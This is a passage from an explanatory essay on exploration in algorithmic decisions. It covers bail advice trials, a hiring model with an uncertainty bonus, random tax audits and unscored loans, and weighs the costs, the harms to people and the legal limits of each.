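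The difference in the last row is 25 whatever the value of T, which nobody knows. The advice therefore prevented five offences and 25 needless detentions, even though no one saw how any jailed defendant would have behaved if released. This calculation is valid only if a defendant's behaviour depends on whether they are released, not on how the judge reached the decision, and if releasing one person doesn't affect how others behave.

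The trial measures less exactly what would happen if the algorithm decided alone. If the algorithm would have released 40 people whom the judges jailed, anywhere from none to all of them might have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining outcomes from both halves of the trial. A developer retraining the algorithm would still have no labels for those 40 people, so the trial is more useful for measuring the algorithm's value than for correcting its errors.

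### Interviewing uncertain candidates

An unsuccessful interview does much less harm than a bad loan or a wrongful release, so hiring is a natural place to explore. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on their CVs alone, and about 90% of the interviews didn't lead to a hire.

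The researchers trained two models on applicants from 2016 and 2017 who had got an interview. They then had each model choose among the applicants of 2018 and early 2019, and retrained it after every 100. One model simply picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty, so that an applicant's score was

predicted chance + 1.96 × B,

where B is larger for people whose features are unusual in the training data.

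For example, suppose a typical applicant has a predicted chance of 12% and a B of 1 point, while an unusual one has a predicted chance of 9% and a B of 4 points. Their scores are about 14 and 17, so the unusual applicant gets the interview. Once the model has about four times as much data on people like the unusual applicant, their B falls to 2 points. If their predicted chance is still 9%, their score falls to about 13, and the typical applicant comes first. The bonus shrinks as the model gets more data, so an unfamiliar group keeps its advantage only if its members do well.

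| Selection method | Estimated share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Retrained model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Retrained model with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of all applicants. Compared with recruiters, the ordinary model cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the model with the bonus more than doubled it. Both models also chose people the company was much more likely to hire than those the recruiters chose.

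By these estimates, the ordinary model would have produced five more hires per 100 interviews than the model with the bonus, so after 16 months the benefits of exploration hadn't made up for the lost hires. A longer trial might have a different result, since the benefit of learning comes later. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality, the exploring models learned about the changes more effectively.

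Most of the people whom the models chose had never had an interview, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have done. They did this in three ways:

- Among people who did get an interview, they checked whether those with higher model scores were more likely to be hired. They were, whereas the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring.
- They reweighted the people who got an interview to resemble those the models chose. The hiring rates in the table come from this method.
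- They compared strict and lenient recruiters, since the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters did no better than those who got past lenient ones.

Reweighting assumes that recruiters didn't use information missing from the data to identify promising applicants. The comparison of recruiters supports this assumption, as does their not having met the applicants at this stage. But recruiters did see some extra details, such as the name of an applicant's university, while the researchers' data included only its rank and location.

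The experiment replayed old records, which limited how much either model could learn. If the exploring model chose 50 theatre graduates but the company had interviewed only five of them, the model learned five outcomes instead of 50. It would remain uncertain and keep choosing theatre graduates for longer than a model in real use. The high share of Black and Hispanic interviewees may partly reflect this slower learning.

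Exploration also can't correct a biased label. Here the label was whether the company hired the person, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that managers' biases may affect it. If interviewers underrate people from some group, interviewing more people from that group produces more unfair judgments, and a retrained model will learn from those too.

An uncertainty bonus can also favor the wrong cases. When Henderson and colleagues tried one on tax returns, it selected more people with high incomes but found no more unreported tax than choosing the returns with the highest predictions. The model's predictions for high incomes varied a lot, possibly because underpayment there is hard to predict or because even a thorough audit misses some of it. More audits can't remove uncertainty of that kind, so the bonus may keep selecting these returns without improving the model's predictions.

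### Cost, harm and legal limits

Monedo's unscored loans illustrate the financial cost. Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375, 17.33% interest and recovery of half the money owed on a bad loan. On those figures, each unscored loan would lose about $80, or roughly $158,000 for the whole sample. If the sample led to improvements worth $4 a loan, the lender would earn this back after about 40,000 loans, close to the number of approved loans in the data. A small lender might never recover the cost, but several could pool their random loans if they served similar customers.

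Lending this way also harms some borrowers. About 1,300 of the 1,967 people with unscored loans fell at least three months behind, some 530 more than if they had repaid as well as the borrowers the model approved. Many of them might have been better off if they had been refused. A lender could reduce the harm by making its random loans smaller or charging less interest, but the new data would then come from loans that are easier to repay, and the model would need to account for that.

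Refusing to explore also hurts people, although the harm is harder to see. D'Amour notes that the lender bears most of the loss when a borrower defaults, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant who would have repaid. A lender that considers only its own profit therefore has too little reason to look for its false rejections. This is an argument for regulators to require some exploration or help pay for it.

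The argument is weaker for bail, because the people most at risk are potential victims who have no say in the experiment. Comparing judges avoids this objection, since it uses decisions that courts have already made. Randomising advice also avoids it, unless there is strong reason to think the advice makes judges' decisions worse.

For tax audits, the main objection is the burden on honest people. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, choosing all 600 audits at random instead of by highest prediction added about 100 audits that found nothing significant. Choosing only a tenth of them at random added about 11. There is also a legal reason for some exploration, because US federal agencies must by law estimate their improper payments, and official guidance in 2018 required those estimates to be statistically valid. Even so, the number of random audits has been falling, and the IRS has been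 under pressure to reduce it further.

Employers who want to explore face legal limits on using race or sex to choose candidates. Quotas often attract lawsuits, and a bonus based partly on race might too. Li and colleagues therefore tested a version without information about race, ethnicity or sex. It still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did, because the bonus also rewards unusual education and work experience.

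Privacy law may limit lenders more. Kozodoi and colleagues' methods require a lender to keep records on people it refused. Monedo's records covered 2,409 features, including bank transactions and how applicants behaved on its website. People who never became customers have good reason to want that data deleted. Making random loans requires less of it, because borrowers consent to the lender keeping records of their loans, and the lender can calculate the weights from the approval probability it chose.
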